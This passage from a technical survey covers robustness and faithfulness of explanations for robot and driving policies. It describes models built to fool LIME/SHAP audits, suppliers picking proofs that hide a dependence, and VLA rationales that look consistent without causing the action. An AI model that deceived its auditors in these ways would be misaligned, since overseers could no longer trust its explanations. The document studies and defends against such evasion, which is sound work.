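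LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output by running the network on many altered copies of that input. LIME, for example, fits a simple substitute model to the resulting outputs. These methods have a different weakness, which is that many of the altered copies are unlike anything the network would meet in use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Slack and colleagues exploited this by training models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the altered copies, so that the explanations showed no discrimination.

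In the warehouse, the policy's supplier could be the adversary. Suppose the policy stops for yellow tape, but responds to the carton instead whenever parts of the image are greyed out, as they are in LIME's copies. An inspector who used LIME would conclude that the policy responds to cartons. Filming the aisle with and without the tape would be a better test, because no part of those images would be greyed out.

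### Measuring stability

Explanation robustness is the degree to which an explanation stays the same, or stays correct, when inputs change. Most measures cover only whether it stays the same. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, treat each map as a long list of numbers and measure the angle α between the maps before and after an attack:

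R = max over |δ| ≤ ε of [ 2 × sin(α/2) − γ × change in prediction ]

R is close to 0 if no allowed perturbation turns the map, and can approach 2 if one reverses it. The last term, weighted by γ, steers the search towards perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged. In the toy network, the map turns 45 degrees when it changes from (0, 2) to (1, 1), which gives R a value of 0.77 without the last term.

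Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, propose an Explainability Stability Index (ESI) that covers a range of perturbation sizes. With D(ε) for the average change in the attribution scores at size ε:

ESI = 1 − average over ε from 0 to ε_max of [ D(ε) / D(ε_max) ]

An ESI near 1 means that the scores hold steady until the perturbation is near its maximum. For the toy network at (1, 0.5), with ε_max = 0.3, the worst-case change is zero up to 0.25 and constant after that, so the ESI is 1 − 0.05/0.3, or 0.83. It would still be 0.83 if the change were a hundredth as large. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index describes how the change grows, not how large it is, so it can't show whether an operator would notice the change.

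One study tested classifiers on four sets of network security data. On phishing links, an attack called ZOO barely affected the accuracy of one classifier, XGBoost, which averaged about 98% across all attack sizes. Its explanations still shifted, with an ESI of only 0.06 to 0.16 across the tests. ZOO works badly on this kind of classifier and produces something close to random noise, so the explanations may shift even without an adversary. A different attack cut XGBoost's average accuracy to about 36%. These results come from single runs, but they illustrate why a robot's developers would need to test decisions and explanations separately, and with more than one attack.

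### Training for steadier explanations

If curvature causes the problem, developers can try to reduce it. One way is to replace ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, which bends gradually:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz))

With β = 10 in the toy network, the gradient at (1, 0.5) is (0.01, 1.99), almost the same as before. At (0.72, 0.78) it is (0.65, 1.35) instead of (1, 1), so the map turns by about 25 degrees instead of 45. Smoothing can also change decisions. At (0.2, 0.22), the original network has a margin of 0.02, so the robot stops, but the smoothed network has a margin of about −0.04, so the robot drives on.

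Mehrpanah and colleagues compared smoothing with several other methods on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-50 convolutional network and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer from scratch. Lower values of R mean steadier gradient maps.

| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 R | ViT accuracy | ViT R | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Normal |
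| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Normal |
| Smooth units added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | Normal |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times normal |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | Higher, extra passes through the network |
| Larger training steps | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Normal |

Larger training steps gave the best balance. They make it hard for training to settle where small changes to the weights have sharp effects. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this also tends to lower curvature with respect to the inputs. Accuracy rose along with stability, which is unusual for a robustness method. The small dataset may partly explain this, because ordinary training had left a lot of room for improvement. Results also varied widely around the averages. For the ordinary ResNet-50,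 R averaged 0.61 with a spread of 0.5.

These gains often did not carry over to attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives each part of its input. Softmax, the standard way to calculate these weights, makes them add up to one. If nearly all the weight is on one of four image patches, an attack can move it to another, and the distance between the two sets of weights is about 1.4. If every patch must have between 20% and 30% of the weight, the distance can't exceed 0.2. Larger training steps tend to concentrate the weights, which can make attention maps easier to manipulate.

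Replacing softmax with a function that does not force the attention weights to sum to one restored the gains in some versions. But developers then cannot reuse a pretrained network's weights, and most VLAs start from a pretrained transformer. The method would therefore require much more training for the robots that are hardest to explain in other ways.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) describes how adversarial training also replaces noisy gradient maps with sparse ones that mark only a few regions, and explains the effect mathematically for two-layer ReLU networks. If an adversary can change each pixel by up to ε, the output can change by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so training against such attacks in effect penalizes this sum and pushes many small gradients towards zero. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*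 (2026) cites earlier findings that robust networks rely more on shapes, which may also make their maps tidier, and an operator could easily mistake a tidy map for an accurate one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add explanations to the training objective. They adjust the network's weights to reduce a total of four parts:

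classification error + λ₁ × (change in prediction and map under attack) + λ₂ × (gap between map and reference) + λ₃ × (other penalties)

Each λ sets the importance of one part. On eight sets of photographs, their networks classified between 42% and 98% of images correctly under attack, compared with between 4% and 77% for the best competing method on each set. Accuracy without an attack was similar, and training took 16% longer. The main comparison leaves out ordinary adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the explanation terms. However, Chen and colleagues report that removing any of the added parts worsened either robustness or explanation quality.

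The evidence on the explanations themselves is mixed. On seven of the eight sets, removing the regions the map marked lowered the network's confidence more than it did with ordinary training, which is a good sign. But keeping only those regions also lowered confidence more on seven of the eight, so the maps more often left out something the network needed.

The reference used to score the maps is another weakness. To avoid paying people to mark the important regions, Chen and colleagues used a greyscale copy of each image, reasoning that contrast often follows the outlines of objects. Taken literally, this method would give a map a higher score for marking bright areas, so in the warehouse a map that marked a white floor would score higher than one that marked a dark carton.

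### Stable explanations that are wrong

Chen and colleagues warn that a map can be very stable and still mark a misleading region. In an extreme example, the ResNet-50 with smooth units added after training produced the most stable maps in the comparison, but its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

In the toy network, the rule "the robot stops whenever nearness is above 0.2" stays the same however much anyone alters the reading, yet it is wrong when the floor is dark. The gradient scores jump from (0, 2) to (1, 1), but they are correct both times because the slope of m differs between the two readings. Training the network to have a constant slope might fix the instability, but training only the scores to stay constant may make the explanation worse.

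A stable explanation can also hide a real change in how an agent makes decisions. In the maze game that Atrey and colleagues studied, the maps barely reflected how much an altered score harmed the agent, yet this would improve the maps' rating on a measure such as R.

A better test would check whether the explanation changes when, and only when, the network's reason for its decision changes. Researchers rarely know a network's true reason, but they can use an attack to create a known one. If a robot acts correctly without a patch and wrongly with it, and an unaltered print of the same size has no effect, then the pattern on the patch caused the error and a good explanation should mark it. The Pong image from Huai and colleagues is a single trial of this kind, and the explanation failed it.

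### Physical robots

Tests of manipulated explanations on physical robots are hard to find. Huai and colleagues used video games, *ARB4WM* used a simulated arm, and the other experiments used photographs or tables of data. Most of the adversaries could set individual pixels or alter the network. A printed pattern would have to mislead both the policy and the explainer through a real camera as the distance and angle change, which is probably harder than misleading the policy alone.

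A moving robot also produces a new map with every image. If the marks jump from the carton to the ceiling and back within a second, the operator might notice that something is wrong. But ordinary camera noise can also make maps flicker, and averaging them over time to reduce the flicker could remove this warning sign.

A better test could build on the toy duck experiment described earlier, in which a patch made a real arm fail most of its trials. Researchers could run similar trials, compute a saliency map for each image and count how often the map marks the patch. They would then need to repeat the count with patches designed to stay unmarked, since saliency maps that mark ordinary patches may still miss those.

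## Can an explanation itself be proved correct?

Engineers can use a verifier to check some explanations as well as decisions. One such explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take within a stated range. Gradient scores and saliency maps do not provide this guarantee. A sufficient reason is still only as reliable as the readings it is based on, which an adversary may have forged.

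### Freeing one input at a time

Let π be the policy and x the current reading. A set of inputs S is a sufficient reason for the decision π(x) if:

for every x′ in the stated range that has the same values as x for the inputs in S, π(x′) = π(x)

All the inputs together always form a sufficient reason, but an uninformative one. A useful reason is minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any input is removed from the set. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, describe a simple way to find one:

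1. Hold every input at its current value.
2. Free one input, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Ask a verifier whether the decision can now change. If it can't, leave the input free. If it can, hold the input at its current value again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining input, without holding again any input already freed.

The inputs still held fixed at the end form the reason. It is minimal because the verifier found a counterexample when each of them was freed, and freeing more inputs later cannot remove a counterexample.

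The toy network from earlier sections has two inputs, floor brightness (x₁) and obstacle nearness (x₂), and the robot stops when m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 is above zero. Suppose each input can range from 0 to 2 and the reading is (1, 0.5). The algorithm first lets brightness vary while holding nearness at 0.5. If brightness is at least 0.5, m is 0.6. If it is lower, m equals brightness plus 0.1, which is at least 0.1. The robot stops in every case, so the algorithm leaves brightness free. It then lets nearness vary too, but a nearness of zero gives m = −0.4 and the robot doesn't stop, so the algorithm fixes nearness at 0.5.

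"Nearness is 0.5" is therefore a proven reason for the stop. Brightness alone is not sufficient, because holding brightness at 1 and setting nearness to 0 gives −0.4.

The same procedure gives better answers than the gradient did when an adversary changed the toy robot's readings:

| Reading | Decision | Gradient scores (brightness, nearness) | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | Stop | (0, 2) | Nearness |
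| (0.72, 0.78), after an attack on the explanation | Stop | (1, 1) | Nearness |
| (0.05, 0.3), dark floor | Drive on | (1, 1) | Brightness and nearness |
| (0.35, 0.3), after somebody shines a lamp | Stop | (0, 2) | Brightness and nearness |

The attack in the second row changed the gradient scores but not the proven reason. In the last row, the gradient missed brightness, but the proven reason includes it because the robot would keep driving at the same nearness if the floor were dark enough.

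### A proven reason for a forged reading

Suppose that an adversary interferes with the distance sensor, so that nearness falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the obstacle stays where it is. The margin m is then 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the robot drives on. The algorithm lets brightness vary and finds that m never rises above −0.2. If nearness can vary too, the robot can stop, so the algorithm holds nearness at 0.1. This proves that "nearness is 0.1" is a sufficient reason for driving on.

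The proof is valid and explains the decision correctly, but it doesn't show whether the reading is true, because the verifier's calculation includes only the network and the range of each input, not the aisle. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) point out in *VeriX* that their method also explains a prediction whether or not that prediction is accurate.

The reason can still help an operator who suspects an attack. If the attack altered only inputs outside the reason, the inputs in the reason kept their true values, and the proof guarantees the same decision for the true reading. So an attack that changed the decision must have altered at least one input in the reason. Here the only such input is nearness, so the operator knows to compare the distance sensor with another source. This argument holds only if the true reading lies within the range that the proof covers.

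### Reasons in camera images

VeriX limits each freed pixel to a change of at most ε, which excludes many of the images that no camera could take. ε has to suit the image, because if it is smaller than the decision radius, no allowed change can alter the decision and the reason contains no pixels. For one handwritten zero, Wu and colleagues found that every pixel was irrelevant at an ε of 1%.

The size of the reason depends on the order in which the algorithm frees pixels. VeriX first changes each pixel separately to measure how much the network's confidence shifts, then frees pixels in order from least to most influential. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with ε at 5%, the average reason contained 181 pixels and took about three minutes to compute. Freeing pixels in random order increased the average to 294. The digit network was tiny, with two hidden layers of ten units each. On traffic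 signs of 1,024 pixels, with ε at 0.5%, the average reason contained 357 pixels and took 14 minutes.

Some of the held pixels were in empty parts of the image. To recognise a 2, for example, the network also needs certain background pixels to be dark, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. Wu and colleagues found something similar in a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. The explanation for its estimates included the painted lines, as expected, but also a patch of bare tarmac at the bottom of the image, where the centreline would appear if the aircraft were in a different position.

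Each time VeriX holds a pixel fixed, the verifier has found an altered image that changes the prediction. This image is a counterfactual explanation, so the method produces one for every pixel in the reason without extra computation.

The team compared VeriX with Anchors, which chooses segments of an image by sampling. Anchors needed only 13 seconds per digit. But when the team combined the segments Anchors chose with up to 1,000 other images, the prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. This test is harsher than the one VeriX's explanations must pass, because another image can change a pixel by far more than 5%.

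The limit on ε is also a serious weakness for a robot. The warehouse robot described earlier stopped for yellow tape instead of the carton. If changing the tape's colour by 5% made no difference, VeriX could leave the tape out of the reason, even though the robot might drive on if somebody took the tape down. Similarly, a printed sign could have changed the decision even if none of its pixels are in the reason.

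### Reasons for a sequence of actions

An operator may want to know why a robot followed a whole path. Bassan and colleagues extended the definition to cover several steps. The reason can include different inputs at each step, and holding those inputs fixed must guarantee the entire sequence of actions.

They tested this on two kinds of navigation policy. In GridWorld, an agent with eight inputs moves in four directions on a simulated grid. TurtleBot is a small wheeled robot whose policy has nine inputs: seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to its target. The GridWorld networks had two layers of 8 neurons, and the TurtleBot networks had two layers of 32.

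Links between steps can make an explanation shorter. When TurtleBot turns 30 degrees, each laser points where its neighbour pointed before, so fixing a reading at one step also fixes a reading at the next. The team compared four methods. One copies the network once per step and treats the copies as a single large network. Another explains each step separately and ignores the links. A third, incremental method works through the steps in order and uses the links, but needs only one copy of the network in each query.

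The backward method searches for small sets of inputs that could change an action if they were altered, and traces each set back through earlier steps. Every sufficient reason must include at least one input from each of these sets, so the smallest collection of inputs that meets this condition is the smallest possible reason. The other methods may find only a minimal reason, meaning one from which no input can be removed, even if a different reason with fewer inputs exists.

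| Method, on TurtleBot | Average time | Average inputs in the reason | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large network | 18 min | 6 | 91% |
| Each step separately | 1 s | 24 | 100% |
| Incremental | 13 min | 6 | 97% |
| Backward, smallest reason | 4 min | 5 | 97% |

The averages cover only the cases solved within the time limit of three hours per step. In one GridWorld example, five inputs guaranteed an eight-step path: part of the agent's position at the start and one obstacle sensor at the sixth step. An explanation this short would fit easily on an operator's screen.

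Bassan's team also used the attribution methods LIME and SHAP to choose the same number of inputs. For single TurtleBot decisions, LIME's choices formed a sufficient reason in 20% of cases and SHAP's in 23%. For sequences of two or more steps, neither method exceeded about 2% on either task. An operator should therefore not assume that the highest-scoring inputs guarantee the decision. The scores may still be correct, since LIME and SHAP are not designed to find sufficient reasons.

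The TurtleBot results cover only cases where the robot turned left or right at every step except perhaps the last. The effect of driving forward would be harder to put into a formula, because it changes the laser readings in ways that depend on the shape of the room.

An attacker can also break the links between steps. If an adversary forges one laser reading halfway through a turn, that reading no longer matches its neighbour's earlier reading, and a short reason that relies on the match may not guarantee the actions. The 24-input reasons don't use the links, so they would still hold. An engineer who expects tampering might reasonably prefer these longer reasons.

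### Faster proofs and larger networks

The basic algorithm needs one verifier query per input, and the queries get harder as more inputs become free. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries and to make each one easier.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces VeriX+, which tries to free a batch of pixels with one query and splits the batch in half if this fails. Given the same pixel order, it produces the same reason as VeriX in less time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also reuses work between queries. A verifier that splits a problem into cases can start the next query from the cases it has already found, since only a few more pixels have become free.

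Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network instead. They merge neurons that behave alike and add error bounds, so the smaller network's output is a range that always contains the original network's output. Any reason proven sufficient for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program checks the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample does not work there, the program splits some merged neurons and tries again.

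This cut the average time for a traffic sign from 6.5 hours to 2.8, for a small photograph from 31 minutes to 20, and for a handwritten digit from 3.5 minutes to 2. It also helps when the program runs out of time, because the inputs held at that point still form a valid reason, though a longer one. After 100 seconds, the average reason for a digit contained 204 pixels, compared with 409 when the program used the full network throughout.

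A program cannot simply test each input separately and free all those that pass. In the toy network at (0.2, 0.4), m is 0.2 and the robot stops. If each input can change by up to 0.15, neither brightness nor nearness alone can change the decision. But if both fall by 0.15, m is −0.1 and the robot drives on.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles such combinations with linear bounds, which limit how much each input can contribute to the worst case. In this example, the linear lower bound on m is 0.15 at the current reading. Freeing brightness can lower the bound by 0.125, and freeing nearness can lower it by 0.175. The program can therefore free brightness, but not both. With thousands of pixels, it searches for the largest set whose total contribution fits within the margin, and frees that set all at once.

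Linear bounds can be too cautious. Here the program could not use them to free nearness alone, although the exact calculation shows that nearness can be freed. FAME therefore tightens the bounds as it goes and tests the remaining inputs one at a time. Boumazouza and colleagues report that FAME finds smaller reasons and runs faster than VeriX+ on medium and large networks. They also say they produced the first reasons of this kind for a ResNet, using small colour photographs. These reasons are provably sufficient but may include inputs that an exact verifier could free.

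*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) reduces the number of queries much further, from N to about log N for an image with N pixels, or from 784 to about 10 for a handwritten digit. But ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about a thousand possible reasons, a tiny fraction of all possible sets of pixels, so the quality of the result must depend heavily on how well the program ranks the pixels beforehand.

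### Proven limits on attributions

Researchers can also prove a limit on how far an adversary can change an attribution. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) calculate ranges for every step of the network, then for every step of the gradient calculation that runs back through it. These ranges give an upper limit on how much the gradient can change.

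In the toy network, the gradient is (1 − s, 1 + s), where s is the slope of the second ReLU. At (1, 0.5), s stays at 1 for any ε below 0.25, so the method can certify the scores (0, 2). At ε = 0.28, s may be 0 or 1, so interval bounds put the brightness score between 0 and 1 and the nearness score between 1 and 2.

The method also covers small changes to the network's weights, though flipping the sign bit of a large weight would probably exceed the allowed change. Developers can include the bounds in training. Wicker and colleagues report that only their training method produced networks with such certificates on all six datasets they tried.

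Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without requiring bounds on every layer. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) computes saliency maps for many noisy copies of an image, discards the weaker scores in each map, and averages the results. It then certifies how many of the k highest-scoring pixels must stay in the top k after any perturbation up to a given length.

The argument resembles the one for smoothed decisions. If a pixel is marked on a share p of the noisy copies, a perturbation of length r can lower that share to no less than:

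Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. A pixel's highest possible share follows from the same formula with a plus sign. Suppose σ is 0.2 and a pixel on the carton is marked on 93% of copies, while a pixel on the ceiling is marked on 31%. A perturbation of length 0.1 could lower the carton pixel's share to 84% and raise the ceiling pixel's to 50%, so the carton pixel still ranks higher. The ceiling pixel cannot outrank it until the length reaches about 0.2.

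A certificate for the top 100 pixels might guarantee that 60 of them stay in the top 100, leaving an adversary free to move the other 40. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to close this gap by certifying each pixel of the map instead of giving a single score for the whole image.

These certificates guarantee only that an explanation is stable, so they would not rule out an explanation map that always marked the ceiling. A verifier would reject the ceiling as a sufficient reason for stopping if changing the rest of the image could make the robot drive on.

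### Cost, competing reasons and size

A robot that makes ten decisions a second cannot wait 2.8 hours for an explanation of one, but people investigating a collision can, if the robot recorded its inputs. Bassan et al. (2025) also argue that better verifiers will automatically make explanations faster. That seems right, but explanations will probably remain harder to prove than single decisions, because they need many queries and often have to cover larger changes to the input. Even one such query is mostly infeasible for a VLA.

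Another objection is that a decision can have several minimal reasons, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026) note. At the reading (0.2, 0.4), if inputs can change by up to 0.15, "brightness is 0.2" and "nearness is 0.4" are each enough to guarantee the stop. The algorithm returns whichever input it tries to free last. A supplier who wanted to hide the robot's dependence on floor brightness could therefore free brightness first and show the operator a valid proof that mentions only nearness.

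Wu and colleagues suggest using size as a rough sign of trustworthiness, because the smaller reasons in their experiments also looked more sensible. This is weak support, since looking sensible only makes a reason plausible. Size also cannot distinguish between two reasons that each have one input. It is better to compute several reasons and show what they have in common. Having several can also help an investigator. In this example, any attack within the limit that changed the decision must have altered an input in each reason, and therefore both brightness and nearness.

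An operator can read a reason with five inputs, but not a list of 357 pixels. Drawing the pixels over the image helps, though scattered background pixels may look like noise even when the network depends on them. A coarser verifier makes reasons larger. When Wu and colleagues switched to one that only propagates bounds, the average reason for a digit grew from 181 pixels to 331.

Exact values can also make a reason less useful, because "nearness is 0.5" covers only one value and the operator would probably like to know which values make the robot stop. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) replaces fixed values with inequalities that define a whole region of inputs. For the toy network, "nearness is above 0.4" guarantees a stop at any brightness from 0 to 2, whereas the decision tree's limit of 0.2 came with no such guarantee. The disadvantage is again run time, which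 grew more steeply with the number of layers for one of the paper's methods than it did for VeriX.

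## Does a robot's stated reasoning show why it acted?

Some VLAs output a rationale, which is text about what they are doing, along with movements. The warehouse robot's screen might show "A carton is blocking the aisle, so the robot should stop." Unlike a formally proven explanation, a rationale is available for large models, and an operator can read it in a few seconds. But the robot's own network generates the rationale, and it can learn to produce sensible reasons without using them to choose its actions.

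### How a VLA generates text and actions

A reasoning VLA first generates a rationale, then uses it as an extra input when it generates movements. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a model from the VLA π0. At each stage of a task, it outputs the whole plan, the steps it has completed and the next step, such as picking up a can of soup. To create training examples, the team had Google's Gemini model divide videos of robot tasks into steps and describe each one, and people checked the results. Because Gemini described the movements after they happened, the VLA learned to generate plausible descriptions of movements, regardless of what caused them.

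Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two errors:

0.5 × error in the text + 0.5 × error in the movements

When the network generates movements, it receives the image and the instruction as well as the text. It can therefore learn the correct movements from the image and instruction alone, and this summed loss does not penalise it for ignoring the text.

A robot's text and actions can agree without one causing the other. Suppose a simplified warehouse robot has a network that reduces each camera image to a single number, s, which is higher when an obstacle seems closer. The network displays "carton ahead" if s is above 0.5 and stops the robot if s is above 0.6. The text and the stop almost always occur together, but only because both depend on s. Deleting the text would not prevent the stop, and if s is 0.55, the robot displays "carton ahead" but keeps driving.

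A real VLA has thousands of such internal numbers, and both the text and the movements depend on them. In a reasoning VLA, the text can also influence the movements directly, because the network takes the text as input. The strength of this influence can differ between models and tasks, so researchers have to measure it.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance and faithful if it reflects how the robot chose its action. Reasoning can be one without the other. For example, generating the words "carton ahead" might help the network track the carton, even if yellow tape on the shelf triggered the stop. That reasoning would be functional but unfaithful. If the robot drives into the carton while its screen accurately shows "following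 the painted line", its reasoning is faithful but did not improve its performance.

They also distinguish two definitions of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the text to be part of the causal chain that leads to the action. If somebody overwrites "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the vehicle has to turn right, regardless of the original image. Testing this requires changing the text and observing the movement. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the text fit the image and the movement, which a person or program can judge from a recording.

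Taken literally, the mechanistic definition allows the image to affect the movement only through the text. This is very strict, because an instruction like "turn right" does not specify how sharply to turn or where the kerb is. Any practical driving model needs the image for such details and would fail the definition. It is more useful to ask how much of the action depends on the text.

### A critic for rationales

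Foutter and colleagues first examined whether better driving goes with better rationales. They used Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from NVIDIA, and compared a version trained on demonstrations with one also trained with reinforcement learning. For each of 200 driving images, an annotator judged whether the two versions' rationales differed and whether each one fitted the scene. The team then checked which version had predicted a path closer to the real driver's.

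The link between the rationale and the vehicle's path was weak. Reinforcement learning improved the vehicle's sideways position most reliably when it had also improved the rationale. But the path often improved when the rationale had stayed the same or got worse, and sometimes when the rationale didn't fit the scene either before or after training. One person made these judgements. They show only which changes occurred together, and a rationale could get worse overall and still affect the path.

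The team then built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. It checks a rationale that has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a choice of manoeuvre. The critic compares five pairs:

- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

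A rationale counts as consistent only if all five pairs are consistent. During reinforcement learning, the team rewarded a driving model both for predicting accurate paths and for scoring well with the critic. They trained it on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table shows how often Gemini judged the results consistent.

| Training | All five pairs | Image and description | Justification and path |
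|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching expert rationales | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reward for accurate paths and the critic's score | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Training with the critic raised overall consistency by 4 percentage points over the reward for expert rationales. Compared with the reward for accurate paths alone, it raised consistency by 18 points but increased the average error of the predicted path by about 4%. Nearly four in ten rationales still contained at least one inconsistency.

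Gemini labelled the examples that trained the critic and also scored the final results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's own tendencies. A comparison with four people's labels for 100 rationales was fairly reassuring, as Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both its text and its path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so the 1.6-fold improvement they report could easily be chance. More importantly, both models failed in over 90% of the scenes. In one, Alpamayo's rationale was to yield to a cyclist, but its path changed direction without slowing down.

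Consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness because an action caused by the text should also match it. This assumes the network uses words in their ordinary sense. A robot trained on mislabelled recordings might turn left whenever its text contained "turn right". The text would then cause the turn, but the two would fail the consistency check.

A rationale can be consistent without showing why the robot acted. The robot that stops for yellow tape might give the rationale "There is a carton in the aisle. The carton blocks the way. Stop." The carton is there, each sentence follows from the one before, and the robot stops, so all five pairs are consistent. But the robot stops because of the tape, and it would drive on if someone took down the tape and left the carton.

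### Editing the text

Researchers can test whether a rationale affects the action by replacing it and keeping everything else the same. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* with DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter reasoning VLA. The model generates a new rationale before every ten movements, so the team could intercept the text each time. They ran ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove or putting a bowl on a plate. All ten used the same scene, so the image did not show which task the robot should do.

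A program swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the rationale or both. For example, it might change "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". The team ran 600 trials of each combination.

| Instruction | Rationale | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Generated from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Generated from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
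| Objects swapped | Generated from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The clearest evidence is in the last two rows, where the robot received the same wrong instruction and started from the same positions, but a correct rationale raised its success rate by 48 percentage points. Success rose on all ten tasks, but unevenly. It went from 3% to 90% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10% for putting a wine bottle on a rack. If the rationale merely described what the robot was going to do anyway, replacing it would not have changed the success rate.

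The rationale alone did not determine the action. Before the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that a correct rationale would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. The gap was 38 points, which they report as a failed prediction. The wrong instruction probably still influenced the movements, but the conflict between the two texts may also have caused some failures. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adding a correct rationale and how much from removing a wrong one. A trial with the wrong instruction and no rationale would help separate these two effects.

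The result for a correct instruction with a swapped rationale may understate the effect of a wrong rationale, because most of the substitute names referred to objects that were not in the scene. Trinh and colleagues looked at five of these trials in detail, all with the stove. The robot succeeded in the three where the rationale named an absent object. In the two where the rationale named the cream cheese, which was on the table, the robot acted on the cream cheese and failed. Five trials are too few to establish the pattern, but they suggest that an adversary who chose the substitute carefully would do more damage than the random swap.

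The effect also depends on the task. Swapping the objects in the rationale lowered success by only 3 to 6 points in three other sets of simulated tasks. In those tasks, the scene or a fixed type of goal determined more of what the robot had to do, so less depended on the language.

### Correcting the text

A rationale that influences the action could help make a robot safer, because a program could correct mistakes in the text before the robot moves. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested this with a method called TRUST. As a VLA generates its rationale, a separate network estimates the chance that the finished text will be correct. When this chance falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten most likely next words or word fragments:

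new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × exp( β × (score of w − average score) )

The score of w is higher if adding it makes a correct rationale more likely, and β sets how strongly the method intervenes. The VLA's weights stay the same.

With Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST raised the share of correct rationales from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by Claude Opus 5. Karnik and colleagues also tested TRUST on 300 simulated drives in which the unaided model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route, and it lowered the collision rate by 30.4%. Some of this gain may be luck, because drives chosen for going badly tend to go better the next time. But TRUST also did better than a method that generated four rationales and used the best one, and that method would have benefited from the same luck.

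In one example of a correction, Alpamayo was approaching a left turn with a yellow arrow, but its rationale was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the team replaced this rationale with text about the yellow arrow, the model planned to slow down and stop.

With DeepThinkVLA, TRUST improved the text but left the robot's task success largely unchanged over 1,509 simulated runs. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%.

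The two teams changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the strong effect that Trinh and colleagues found in the same model. Trinh's team changed which object the text named, in tasks where the image could not settle the question. Karnik's team mostly left the goal unchanged and corrected details that the model could also get from the image, such as whether the gripper was holding something. Karnik and colleagues cite earlier results from Trinh's group that fit this explanation. DeepThinkVLA's movements responded to the names of objects in its rationale, but not to the order of the steps or to words about position.

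The evidence on Alpamayo is harder to reconcile. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) removed or replaced inputs to driving models and found that Alpamayo 1.5's rationale had no measurable influence on its path, which depended mainly on the camera images and the vehicle's recent motion. In OpenREAD, another driving VLA, the rationale had a small influence, but only when the images were removed. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) changed the text in some tests and objects in the image in others. It found only a weak link between rationale and path across four driving VLAs and two benchmarks.

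One possible explanation is that the text matters in only a few situations, such as a junction with two traffic lights, and an average over many ordinary scenes hides the effect. Karnik's result on difficult drives would fit this. The way researchers insert the new text may also affect the results. Until someone runs both kinds of test on the same scenes, developers should not assume that Alpamayo's rationales control its driving.

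### Rationales under attack

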